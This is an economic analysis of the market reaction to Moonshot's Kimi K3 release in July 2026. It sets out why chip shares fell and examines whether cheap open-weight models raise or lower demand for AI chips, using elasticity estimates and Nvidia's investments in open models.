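The Asian figures below come from Choe (2026), *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, except those for SoftBank and Z.ai, which come from Gordon. The New York figures are closing moves from Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026) for July 17.

| Share or index | Move on July 17, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai (open-weight models), Hong Kong | Almost −30% |
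| Cadence (chip-design software) | −9.5% |
| SoftBank (investor in OpenAI), Tokyo | −9.0% |
| Synopsys (chip-design software) | −7.9% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing), Taipei | −7.3% |
| Taipei's main index | −6.5% |
| Tokyo's main index | −4% |
| Shanghai's main index | −3% |
| Meta | −2.8% |
| Alphabet | −2.2% |
| SOX | −1.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.4% |
| S&P 500 | −1.0% |

Seoul is missing from the table because its stock market was closed for a holiday that day, although several reports listed it among the losers. The Kospi, South Korea's main index, had fallen 6.37 percent on Thursday, July 16, and trading in Seoul ended before Moonshot announced K3. CNN's *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) nevertheless attributes a fall of more than 6 percent to K3, and Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* also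 dates the fall to Friday, July 17. *KOSPI Closes Down Over 6% Despite 3.7 Trillion Won in Buying* (Kim, 2026) cites analysts who blamed weak American chip shares, delays in building data centers and profit-taking after a rally.

The Kospi fell 4.46 percent on Monday, July 20, Seoul's first session after the announcement. Shin (2026), in *KOSPI Closes Down Over 4%, Barely Holding Above 6,500*, attributes the fall to K3, the drop in American chip shares and the fighting between the United States and Iran. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, each lost a little over 4 percent, slightly less than the index. Insurers lost about 8 percent and machinery makers about 7 percent. If K3 had been the main cause, the memory makers should have fallen further than the insurers.

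The largest losses on July 17 were at companies whose products K3 could replace. Investors had seen Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as China's best open-weight developer, and K3 was a stronger version of what it offered. Z.ai's shares lost almost 40 percent over two sessions, according to ChinaTechNews. Cadence and Synopsys fell after Bloomberg reported that K3 had designed a working chip in 48 hours using open-source tools instead of commercial design software such as theirs. Investors often treat SoftBank's shares as a stand-in for OpenAI, which was not publicly listed.

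Shares in big American technology companies also fell further than the SOX. In January 2025, by contrast, Meta's shares rose while Nvidia's fell sharply. In July 2026 investors seem to have worried more about competition between models, although Alphabet also faced a Bloomberg report on Thursday that Google's next model was late after missing internal performance targets.

### The SOX before and after the announcement

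The SOX set its record on June 22. The table divides July into five periods, using daily moves from two editions of *Weekly Wrap*, including the one for July 24 (2026). The remaining moves are calculated from the index's loss up to July 17, reported in *How your winning stock-index fund can turn on a dime* (van Doorn, 2026), and its loss for the whole month, reported in *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026).

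| Period | SOX | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1–15 | −13% | High valuations, a shift from chips to other shares |
| July 16–17 | −6% | K3, TSMC's results, Google's delayed model, oil prices |
| July 20–22 | +6% | Bargain hunting, a report that K3 needs a lot of memory |
| July 23–29 | −16% | Alphabet's spending, a new Chinese memory rival, Nvidia's financing of OpenAI |
| July 30–31 | +8% | Amazon and Microsoft had confirmed their spending plans |

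The SOX was already about 15 percent below its record before anyone could trade on K3, and it was 20 percent below by the close on July 17. Even if K3 caused the whole fall of July 16 and 17, it would account for only about a quarter of July's loss. Its real share is probably smaller. K3 came out during or shortly before Thursday's trading in New York, but *Weekly Wrap* links that day's 4.3 percent fall to SK Hynix's drop in Seoul and to selling in TSMC. On Friday, when K3 was widely known, the index lost only 1.6 percent.

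By July 22 the index was back at its July 15 level. After R1, Nvidia's shares did not fully recover until June. K3 may still have had an effect, since chip shares might have risen further without it. But the 16 percent fall that followed the rebound began a week after the announcement, and other news fits the timing of that fall better.

Chip shares were also too volatile for an event study to detect a small effect, such as a 2 or 3 percent fall caused by K3. On nearly half of July's 22 trading days, the SOX closed up or down by at least 4 percent. If daily moves followed a bell curve, that would imply a standard deviation of a little over 5 percent, and a one-day fall would have to exceed about 10 percent to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level.

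### Other reasons to sell

TSMC published its quarterly results on July 16. Operating profit rose 77 percent and the company raised its outlook, but its shares fell 7.3 percent in Taipei the next day. *Chip dip*, a note from the Swiss bank Pictet, attributes the fall to a profit margin below expectations. TSMC's shares also trade in New York, where investors could react to the results several hours before Taipei's first session after K3. The New York shares lost 2.3 percent on Thursday and another 1.9 percent over Friday and Monday combined. By Tuesday they were above their level before the announcement, after a report that TSMC planned to raise prices by about 10 percent in 2027. Taipei's main index had its largest point gain ever that day, two sessions after its largest point loss, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts biggest point gain ever on strong tech stock rebound* (2026).

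Oil prices rose about 9 percent in the week of K3's launch as the war with Iran escalated, and roughly another 10 percent the week after. Expensive oil adds to inflation, which makes central banks more likely to raise interest rates. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits they expect years from now, and chip share prices depended heavily on such profits. By July 23, traders put the chance of an American rate rise by September at about 80 percent.

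Alphabet gave investors a different worry on July 22. It had spent $44.9 billion on capital investment in the second quarter, mostly on AI infrastructure, while its operations brought in $39.1 billion in cash, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks*. That left free cash flow of about minus $5.8 billion. Alphabet also raised its planned spending for the year. Its shares fell 6.9 percent on July 23. The SOX fell only 0.5 percent that day, then 4.4 percent on July 24. More spending by Alphabet means more chip orders now, but investors could reasonably doubt that a customer would keep spending more than it earned.

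K3 may have made those doubts worse. Steve Hou, head of research at the data firm Silicon Data, said in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that investors were already anxious about capital expenditure, and that open models put pressure on the leaders' prices when they catch up. This is the most plausible way for K3 to have hurt chip shares, because it doesn't depend on K3 itself using fewer chips. The effect would be slow, so it could not be confirmed or ruled out from daily share prices.

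### How borrowed money enlarged the falls

On July 17 the SOX was still up 65 percent for the year, so it must have roughly doubled by the end of June. Many investors had borrowed to buy chip shares. When such shares fall, lenders demand more cash, and investors who have none must sell. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares for this reason. It had invested in Sandisk, a memory maker whose shares rose 858 percent in the first half of the year and then lost almost half their value in July.

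South Korea also had leveraged funds that multiplied the daily move of a single company's shares. A fund that promises twice the daily return might hold $200 million of shares for every $100 million of its investors' money. If the shares fall 10 percent, the holding shrinks to $180 million and the investors' money to $80 million. The fund then has to sell $20 million of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio, and it would have to sell more after a larger fall.

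Samsung and SK Hynix together make up more than half of the Kospi, so forced selling of their shares could move the whole market. An investor interviewed by Fortune (2026) blamed the government for allowing these funds and said they had turned the stock market into a casino. Samsung's shares fell 21 percent in July and SK Hynix's fell 35 percent. Forced selling makes it harder to infer from share prices what investors thought of K3, because a fund that must sell does so regardless of its managers' view of the model.

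### Why Nvidia's rise matters

Nvidia's and Broadcom's shares both rose over July. As of July 17, Nvidia's shares were up 1.4 percent for the month, the only gain among the 30 companies in the SOX chip index, according to van Doorn. Nvidia closed at $211.81 on July 14, two days before the Kimi K3 announcement, and at $212.04 on July 22.

Profit-taking explains the pattern of chip share losses in July 2026 better than a sudden drop in expected demand for AI processors. If investors had thought K3 would reduce the need for AI chips, Nvidia should have been among the biggest losers, since it lost 17 percent in a day after R1. Instead, the biggest losers included Marvell, which had fallen 37 percent in the month by July 17, Intel, which had fallen 32 percent, and Micron, which had fallen 27 percent. Even after these losses, Intel was up 158 percent for 2026 and Micron 197 percent. Nvidia had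 lagged behind the rest of the industry in the spring, so its investors had fewer recent gains to protect.

Investors had another reason to sell memory makers' shares. The industry goes through booms and busts because high prices encourage companies to build factories, and the new supply then pushes prices down. In mid-July, Micron's shares cost 5.7 times the profit analysts expected over the next year, down from 7.9 times at the end of 2025. The share price had almost tripled, but expected profit had risen even faster. Investors probably paid so little for each dollar of expected profit because they thought profits would shrink.

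Investors could have lowered their expectations for later years even though Nvidia's shares rose. Shares of the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials had fallen between 27 and 30 percent by July 17. Chipmakers buy this equipment to meet demand years ahead, so these shares would fall if investors still expected strong chip sales in 2027 but weaker sales afterward. However, most of the SOX's fall came before K3, and investors had for weeks been questioning how long the spending could last.

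The model's hardware needs gave investors another reason not to sell Nvidia. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone that running K3 well takes racks of Nvidia's recent chips, at $4 million to $6 million a rack. He did not think the model changed the economics of computing. On July 20, Micron's shares rose 1.9 percent after Bloomberg reported that K3 needs a lot of memory. So K3 helped some chip shares on at least one day, even if fear of it had hurt them the Friday before.

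### The day the weights came out

Moonshot published the weights at midnight UTC on July 27, according to The Signal, a daily AI newsletter, making the model available to every cloud company. It was nine in the morning in Seoul, so investors there had the whole trading day to react. Although the model had supposedly endangered chip demand, the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung rose 3.24 percent and 1.80 percent, and the Kospi rose 0.97 percent. *South Korean Shares Close Higher on AI Optimism* (Ordonez, 2026) attributes the gains to new AI partnerships, including a $750 billion deal under which Nvidia and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, agreed on long-term chip supply.

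Chip shares looked worse in New York, where Nvidia fell 4.99 percent and AMD 5.17 percent, although Broadcom rose slightly and the Nasdaq lost only 0.18 percent. Financial News' *Nasdaq Falls for Fourth Straight Day as Semiconductors Struggle* (2026) attributes the declines to the stock market debut of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker whose shares rose almost fivefold from their offer price. This explanation fits memory makers better than Nvidia, but Micron, which makes memory, lost only 2.25 percent.

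News about Nvidia's own finances is a better explanation for its fall. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data center. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to, so some of Nvidia's sales would depend on Nvidia taking on its customer's risk. The guarantee doesn't explain AMD's equally large fall. Fear of K3 could explain both, but the weights came out on the promised date, and investors had already had eleven days to consider the release. AMD also used the release to promote its chips as a way to run K3.

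On July 28 the Kospi fell 10.84 percent. SK Hynix lost 14.65 percent and Samsung 13.39 percent, according to The Korea Times' *'Black Tuesday'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) lists four causes: the proposed guarantee, China's progress with chipmaking machines, CXMT's debut, and the popularity of cheap open models such as K3. But K3's weights were already available and CXMT's shares were already trading during Monday's session, when both Korean companies rose. The overnight fall in New York fits the timing better, and the leveraged funds would have added to the selling.

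SK Hynix shares fell another 9.6 percent on July 29, after the company reported a sixfold rise in profit that missed expectations. An analyst quoted in a report carried by Euronext said investors were panic selling because a hoped-for rebound had not come.

### Releases without a fall, and falls without a release

If open-weight releases regularly drove chip shares down, other strong releases should have done so too. The table compares several such releases with days when chip shares fell for other reasons. The figures for those days come from The Star's *Wall St ends lower as tech rally stalls after Nvidia results* (2026) and *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026), and from The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026). The figure for the week of GLM-5.2 comes from Stockopedia's *US stocks weekly*.

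| Date | Event | Chip shares |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | A week after DeepSeek R1 | SOX −9.2% |
| February 26, 2026 | No major open release; the day after Nvidia's results | SOX −3.2% |
| April 24, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | American chip fund up |
| May 12, 2026 | No major open release; profit-taking | SOX −3%, after −6.8% during the day |
| Week of June 16, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | SOX up more than 7%, to a record |
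| Early July 2026 | No major open release; shift from chips to software | −12% in two sessions |
| July 17, 2026 | First full day after K3's announcement | SOX −1.6% |
| July 27, 2026 | K3's weights | American chip fund −2.05% |

DeepSeek V4 is the most useful comparison because it came from the company behind the 2025 selloff and, by July, cost about a seventeenth as much as K3, at $0.87 per million output tokens. Yet the iShares Semiconductor ETF, which holds the companies in the SOX, rose on the day DeepSeek released V4 and again the following Monday, its 18th gain in a row. Nvidia closed at a record high that Monday, according to Parameter.

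DeepSeek's V4 lifted chip shares in China. The chipmaker SMIC rose 11 percent and its smaller rival Hua Hong more than 18 percent, according to AllMind's *China chip stocks rally as new DeepSeek model fuels AI optimism*. Investors expected more orders for Chinese chips because Huawei had said its systems fully supported the model. SMIC also rose by as much as 5.4 percent on the Monday after K3's announcement.

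Nvidia's run ended the day after its record for a reason unrelated to open models. Its shares were down 3.4 percent before trading opened on April 28 because the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of computing, had missed its own targets for users and revenue. The report raised doubts about whether OpenAI could pay for that computing.

When DeepSeek released an open-weight model in late 2025, soon after Google's Gemini 3, Nvidia's shares only edged lower, according to Munene's *NVIDIA Stock Slips as China’s DeepSeek Launches New Open-Source AI Model*. GLM-5.2 came out in a week when chip shares reached new highs. Chip shares lost twice as much over two sessions in early July, when there was no comparable release, as they did on July 16 and 17.

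These are only a few cases, and chip shares were rising fast when V4 and GLM-5.2 came out but falling when K3 did. Good news elsewhere may have hidden small negative effects in April and June, and bad news may have made K3's effect look larger than it was.

### What makes a release move chip shares

A model's distance from the frontier is not enough to predict how chip shares will react. V4 was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which may help explain why American investors ignored it. But K3 came about as close to the leaders as R1 had, and the SOX lost only 1.6 percent on the first full day after K3's announcement, compared with 9.2 percent in the R1 selloff. A low price isn't enough either, since V4 was cheaper than K3 but did not have a larger effect.

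The bigger difference was R1's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which had made the industry's spending on computing look excessive. Coverage of K3 focused on its rankings and price, and ChinaTechNews noted that it was unclear even which chips Moonshot had used. Investors could see K3 as stronger competition for American model developers without expecting demand for chips to fall. Shares in Z.ai and SoftBank fell while Nvidia's held steady, which fits that reading.

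Investors' experience of the January 2025 sell-off probably mattered as well. Big technology companies had increased their AI spending after R1, which gave investors a reason not to sell Nvidia again on similar news. But Hou thought a second shock could have a greater impact because companies had built so much more since then.

High prices and borrowed money can make investors react more strongly to bad news. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, told Axios that investors had stopped treating all news as good for AI and started looking for risks. By that account, chip shares should have been unusually sensitive to K3 when it arrived. The SOX's small loss on July 17 and its recovery by July 22 are therefore fairly strong evidence that investors did not see K3 itself as a large threat to chip demand.

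## Whether cheap open models reduce or raise demand for chips

Investors who sold chip shares after DeepSeek R1 assumed that cheaper AI needs fewer chips. Nvidia argues that lower prices will increase AI use enough to raise chip sales. Its revenue has doubled in the past year, which fits that argument but does not prove it, because sales might have grown faster without cheap models. Whether cheap models raise or reduce demand for chips depends largely on how much AI use grows when prices fall, which economists have only begun to measure.

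### The case for fewer chips

Open models can be more efficient to run than closed ones and so require less infrastructure. Vlastelica lists this among the reasons investors began to doubt chip shares in July 2026. If a company moves its email sorting to a small open model that uses a tenth of the computing, and has no more email to sort than before, it needs a tenth of the chips for that work.

Cheap models could also reduce the money available for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing, and open models limit what they can charge customers. After Kimi K3's launch, the market analyst Tony Sycamore said that estimates of the two companies' value had fallen by $314 billion, according to ChinaTechNews. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, argued that every free model of frontier quality weakens the assumption that AI spending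 will pay off. If investors give up that assumption, they will stop financing chips, even if each task still needs as much computing.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Ramp, which sells companies software to control their spending. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported Ramp's finding that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in early September, down 41 percent from $1.15 in March. The top 1 percent of spenders, who provide about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Morgan Stanley warned that up to $300 billion of bonds issued by independent cloud companies could be vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. Some of these companies built data centers before they had tenants.

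Ramp has an interest in companies worrying about costs. Open models also play only a small direct role in its figures, since 3.6 percent of the businesses on its platform used open-source or Chinese models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the lower average price to price cuts by the leading developers and to customers switching to cheaper models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet. Open models may have helped force those cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes cheap Chinese models as a growing source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

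### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task. Rogelberg (2026) reports that an economist uses this "Jevons paradox" to explain why AI costs keep rising while tokens get cheaper. For example, a law firm that used to pay for AI to read only its most important contracts might have a cheaper model read all of them, several times over. If each task needs a tenth of the computing but people run 15 times as many tasks, chip demand rises by half.

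Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, is the best-known proponent of the view that cheap open models raise demand for chips. The headline of International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) sums up his position as "free AI means more chip demand". The trading firm Citadel Securities argues more carefully that falling token prices are compatible with growing demand for infrastructure if use responds strongly to price. Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring, expected China's open models to increase demand for networking and memory chips in particular. Nvidia sells chips and fund managers may own shares in companies that do, so these forecasts need checking against data.

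The Jevons paradox also requires that savings reach customers. If a closed developer halves the computing its model needs but keeps its price the same, customers have no new reason to use more AI, and chip demand falls. When many hosts offer the same open model, competition forces them to pass the savings on. An efficient open model is therefore better for chip makers than an equally efficient closed one that keeps its old price.

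### How much use has to grow

The two views can be compared with a simple formula. Let k be the factor by which computing per task falls and p the factor by which the price falls. The price elasticity, ε, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, use grows by a factor of p^ε, and chip demand changes by a factor of

p^ε ÷ k

When the price falls exactly as much as computing does, this becomes k^(ε − 1). The table shows the result for several invented cases.

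| Computing per task | Price | Chip demand if ε = 0.8 | Chip demand if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | Falls to a tenth | 0.63 times | 1.58 times |
| Falls to a quarter | Falls to a tenth | 1.58 times | 3.96 times |
| Unchanged | Falls to 40% | 2.08 times | 3.00 times |
| Falls to a tenth | Unchanged | 0.10 times | 0.10 times |

If the computing needed per task and the price per task both fall to a tenth, a price elasticity of 1.2 means 15.8 times as many tasks, so chip demand rises. With an elasticity of 0.8, the number of tasks grows only 6.3-fold and chip demand falls by 37 percent. Chip demand stays level at an elasticity of exactly one.

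The price of a task can fall by more than the computing it requires, because sellers' margins can shrink too. If computing per task falls to a quarter and thinner margins bring the price down to a tenth, chip demand rises as long as the price elasticity of demand is above about 0.6. If the price falls only because competition removes a seller's 60 percent gross margin, each task takes as much computing as before, so any increase in use raises chip demand.

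Prices have probably fallen both because inference has become more efficient and because sellers have accepted thinner margins. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices since 2020, finds that around May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. It attributes the shift to DeepSeek's price war and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But competition can force sellers to pass on efficiency gains as well as to accept thinner margins, so the finding doesn't show how far margins fell. OpenAI's 80 percent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 could also reflect efficiency gains, thinner margins or both.

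The efficiency gains can be very large. OpenAI says that Luna beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of professional work at an estimated cost per task almost 99 percent lower. If the whole difference came from using less computing, customers who switched would have to run nearly a hundred times as many tasks to keep chip demand level, but part of it is surely Anthropic's profit margin.

### When margins pay for chips

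The formula counts only the chips used to serve customers' requests. Leading developers also use their gross profit to buy computing for experiments and training, so a price cut that reduces their margins leaves them less to spend on it.

Suppose customers pay a developer $100, of which it spends $40 on computing to serve them and $60 on computing for research. Competition then cuts the price by 60 percent. With an elasticity of 0.8, use roughly doubles and customers pay $83, all of which the developer needs to serve them. Serving customers takes about twice as many chips as before, but total spending on computing falls from $100 to $83. With an elasticity of 1.2, total spending rises to $120. So if developers spend all their revenue on computing, an elasticity of one again separates falling spending from rising spending, even when efficiency hasn't changed.

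Real developers can spend more or less than they earn. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost 60 percent of its revenue. Investors can cover a shortfall for years, but they can also stop financing data centers well before margins disappear. That is why falling token prices worry holders of cloud companies' bonds.

Faster competition may also increase the number of chips developers need for training. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. After customers had a month to adopt it, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other developers took four-fifths of the lost share. To keep its customers, a developer therefore has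 to keep training new models, as long as it can pay for the chips. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so models probably lose revenue more slowly elsewhere.

### What economists have measured

Nobody has yet measured how total AI use responds to a general fall in prices. The number of customers a single model or host gains by charging less is easier to measure, but many of those customers switch from a competitor, which doesn't increase the total amount of work for chips.

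Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared hosts that offered the same open-weight model at different prices. A host that charged 1 percent less handled about 1.1 percent more tokens. Some of those extra tokens would otherwise have gone to another host, so total use must respond less to price. The economists concluded that there was little scope for a Jevons paradox in the short run, but left open the possibility of one in the long run because companies take time to decide where to use AI.

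Zhang and colleagues compared different models and found a price elasticity of about 0.7. This is probably too low for a single model. Expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Also, if a model's elasticity were below one, its developer could earn more by raising the price. The economists tried to use the release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a natural experiment, but other developers' list prices hardly changed in the following weeks, so they had little price variation to work with.

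*State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that demand was inelastic overall, but it found some evidence of a Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people used for far more tasks.

A discount in the summer of 2026 shows that figures for a single model can mislead. According to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an analysis of OpenRouter's data, use of GPT-5.6 Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra rose 5.6-fold. Their combined share of all tokens on the marketplace rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, while competitors' shares fell. Other developers' models still handled slightly more tokens than before, so some of the added use may have been new, but much of it could have come from customers who would otherwise have chosen another model.

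Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of the price elasticity of demand among the heaviest business users. From August 1 to early September, the effective price businesses paid fell by 22 percent at Anthropic and 38 percent at OpenAI. If the top spenders' prices fell by similar amounts while they cut spending by 10 percent, they used between 15 and 45 percent more tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6 to 0.8. This is only a consistency check on the other estimates, because the price and spending periods don't match exactly and part of the price drop came from customers choosing smaller models.

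Together, the estimates suggest that the short-run elasticity of total use is below one. If so, a price cut that came entirely from efficiency would reduce chip demand for a while. But with an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold price cut would increase use about fivefold, so customers would still need more chips if computing per task fell less than fivefold. The long-run elasticity could easily be above one, since a company that gets cheaper AI today may need a year or two to build new products with it.

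### Spending and orders since R1

Large technology companies have kept increasing their spending since R1. According to figures cited by Zhang and colleagues, the four largest American cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Those forecasts now look too low. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying the company would spend $220 billion in 2026. Alphabet's second-quarter spending amounts to about $180 billion a year, so these two companies alone were on course to spend roughly $400 billion.

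Nvidia's sales have grown even faster. The figures in the table come from Nvidia, except the forecast, which comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

| Nvidia's financial quarter | Revenue |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion |
| November 2026 to January 2027 (forecast) | About $130 billion |

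In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the first full one after K3's launch, Nvidia's revenue rose 20 percent from the previous quarter. The next quarter includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Adjusted for that week, Nvidia's forecast implies that weekly sales will rise by only about 4 percent. Companies often forecast cautiously, but if this forecast is right, growth will slow sharply.

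Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. That would cover more than three years at the October quarter's cost of sales, about $29 billion. Nvidia evidently expects to sell far more than it does now, and it would have a serious problem if demand fell. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, also raised its revenue and spending forecasts in July, on the day Moonshot announced K3.

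There was no sign of spare capacity after K3's launch either. Two weeks later, Jassy said that even $220 billion would not give Amazon enough capacity to meet demand. Rents for older chips should fall early in a glut, but the little evidence available shows no collapse. Hyperstack charged $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip when it ran K3, the same rent DeepSeek assumed for similar chips in its December 2024 report on V3. Hyperstack's figure is one company's price and DeepSeek's is an assumption, so they don't establish a trend.

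AiSeek's news summary *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 13 percent after the November results, despite record sales. It also mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission and changes in Nvidia's leadership. With that much other news, the fall is weak evidence of how open models affect chip demand.

### Why rising sales don't prove the Jevons view

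OpenRouter's growth shows the problem with attributing all growth in use to lower prices. Weekly token use on the marketplace rose from 12 billion in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 percent a year over the same period, or 27-fold in all. If lower prices had caused all the growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.9. But the average list price of the tokens customers bought fell by only 17 percent a year, which would imply an elasticity of 19 under the same assumption.

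Neither number is believable as an elasticity, because much besides prices changed. Models learned to write software and carry out long tasks, and agents now resend large amounts of text at every step. OpenRouter also gained customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere. Across the industry, companies bought chips because they feared falling behind competitors, and investors funded them. All of these would have increased chip sales even if prices had stayed the same.

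Sales are also a poor measure of demand while chips are scarce. Suppose customers want 30 percent more chips than factories can make, and cheap models then cut total demand by 10 percent. Nvidia would still sell every chip. The waiting list would shorten, but Nvidia's revenue would depend on how quickly TSMC and the memory makers expanded production.

A shortage of chips can also prevent the Jevons paradox. Tunguz describes AI vendors as moving from subsidized prices that win market share to prices that protect their margins. Customers then don't get the full benefit of greater efficiency, so they have less reason to increase their use. Hosts of open models compete with one another, but they can't all cut prices and serve more customers if there are no more chips to rent.

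A better test would compare how fast spending on computing grows for different kinds of work. If the Jevons view is right, it should grow especially fast for work that cheap open models can already do, such as sorting email or answering routine questions. If it grows mainly for work that only the newest closed models can do, better models are a more likely cause of rising chip sales than cheaper ones.

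### Nvidia's stake in open models

Nvidia spends heavily to make open models better and more widely used. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026) relays an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license the technology of Poolside, a startup that builds AI models, hiring more than 100 of its engineers, and investing $1 billion in the startup. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

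These sums are small for Nvidia. Even if none of them overlap, they total about $46 billion, less than the company's net income of $65.3 billion in one quarter. The $26 billion plan costs $5.2 billion a year. At a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would recover that if open models raised its chip sales by 1.5 percent. It can therefore justify the spending without being certain that cheap models increase chip demand, though its supply commitments put much more money at risk.

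So far, Nvidia's own models have not been close to the frontier. Nemotron 3 Super, which has 128 billion parameters, was roughly as good as Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku and worse than a Chinese model of about the same size. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August, is a light model that can run on a single graphics processor. The Poolside deal is supposed to produce a model that can compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3.

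Open models could also make Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and the more AI work they and a few closed developers control, the more easily they can move it off Nvidia's hardware. Thousands of smaller companies that run open models have no such alternative. Nvidia also optimizes its models for its own chips, which gives their users a reason to keep using those chips. According to Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, building the models helps the company test its systems and plan new hardware.

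Buying Hugging Face gives Nvidia influence over a site where, by its own count, more than 18 million developers share models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips and that the site would still support other companies' hardware. If Nvidia keeps that promise, AMD and Huawei will also benefit from a larger supply of open models. Huang has since stepped down as chief executive, so his successor will have to decide how to apply the promise.

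The open letter that Nvidia and 24 other organizations published in July 2026 also fits Nvidia's interests. The signatories ask policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing, which would increase chip sales. They also advise organizations to use efficient, specialized models for everything except genuine frontier problems. That advice would reduce computing per task, so it suits Nvidia only if AI use grows to billions of everyday tasks, as they predict.

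Companies with different interests signed the letter later. By August 2 it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI sells closed models that compete with open ones, but it also publishes some open weights and buys a lot of computing power, so chip sellers and closed developers aren't neatly divided over open weights.

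### Memory makers, independent clouds and Chinese chips

Memory makers have the clearest reason to welcome large open models. Mixture-of-experts designs like K3's reduce the need for processors much more than the need for memory, so memory demand could grow even if lower prices increase total use only slightly. Memory makers benefit less when one host serves many customers, because those customers can share one copy of the weights, although each long request needs some memory of its own. Stanley Tang, a fund manager at Sumitomo Mitsui DS, also pointed out that few companies make memory chips. That gives them pricing power while supply is short.

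Independent cloud companies are growing fast, too. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the October quarter, and rose from roughly 31 to 44 percent of its data center sales. Its sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 70 percent, to $60.1 billion. Some of the independent clouds' growth may come from hosting open models, but they also rent chips to closed developers, and Nvidia's figures don't separate the two.

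For these clouds, cheap open models bring a risk as well as customers. A cloud company that borrows to buy chips owes the same interest even if competition halves the price of tokens. It gains only if it sells enough additional computing to make up for the lower price. Large cloud companies can cover a bad year from their other businesses, but a heavily indebted company may have to sell its chips, which would add to any glut.

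Chinese open models increase demand for Chinese chips when Chinese companies run them in China. Huawei and other local suppliers face less competition there from Nvidia, whose forecast assumes no sales of data center computing to China. Huawei said its systems fully supported DeepSeek V4, and shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose after both V4 and K3 were released. Chinese chips have been harder to use for training models than for running finished ones. An earlier attempt by DeepSeek to train on them reportedly failed because of unstable performance and immature software, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also cites conflicting reports about whether a later DeepSeek model was trained on Huawei's chips or Nvidia's.

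Outside China, the same models can help Nvidia. Tao reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, and American companies most likely use Nvidia or AMD chips for this. Chinese developers could therefore take customers from OpenAI while increasing Nvidia's sales in the United States and Huawei's in China. Nvidia would lose if the software that developers write for Huawei's chips made it easy for customers in other countries to switch to those chips too.

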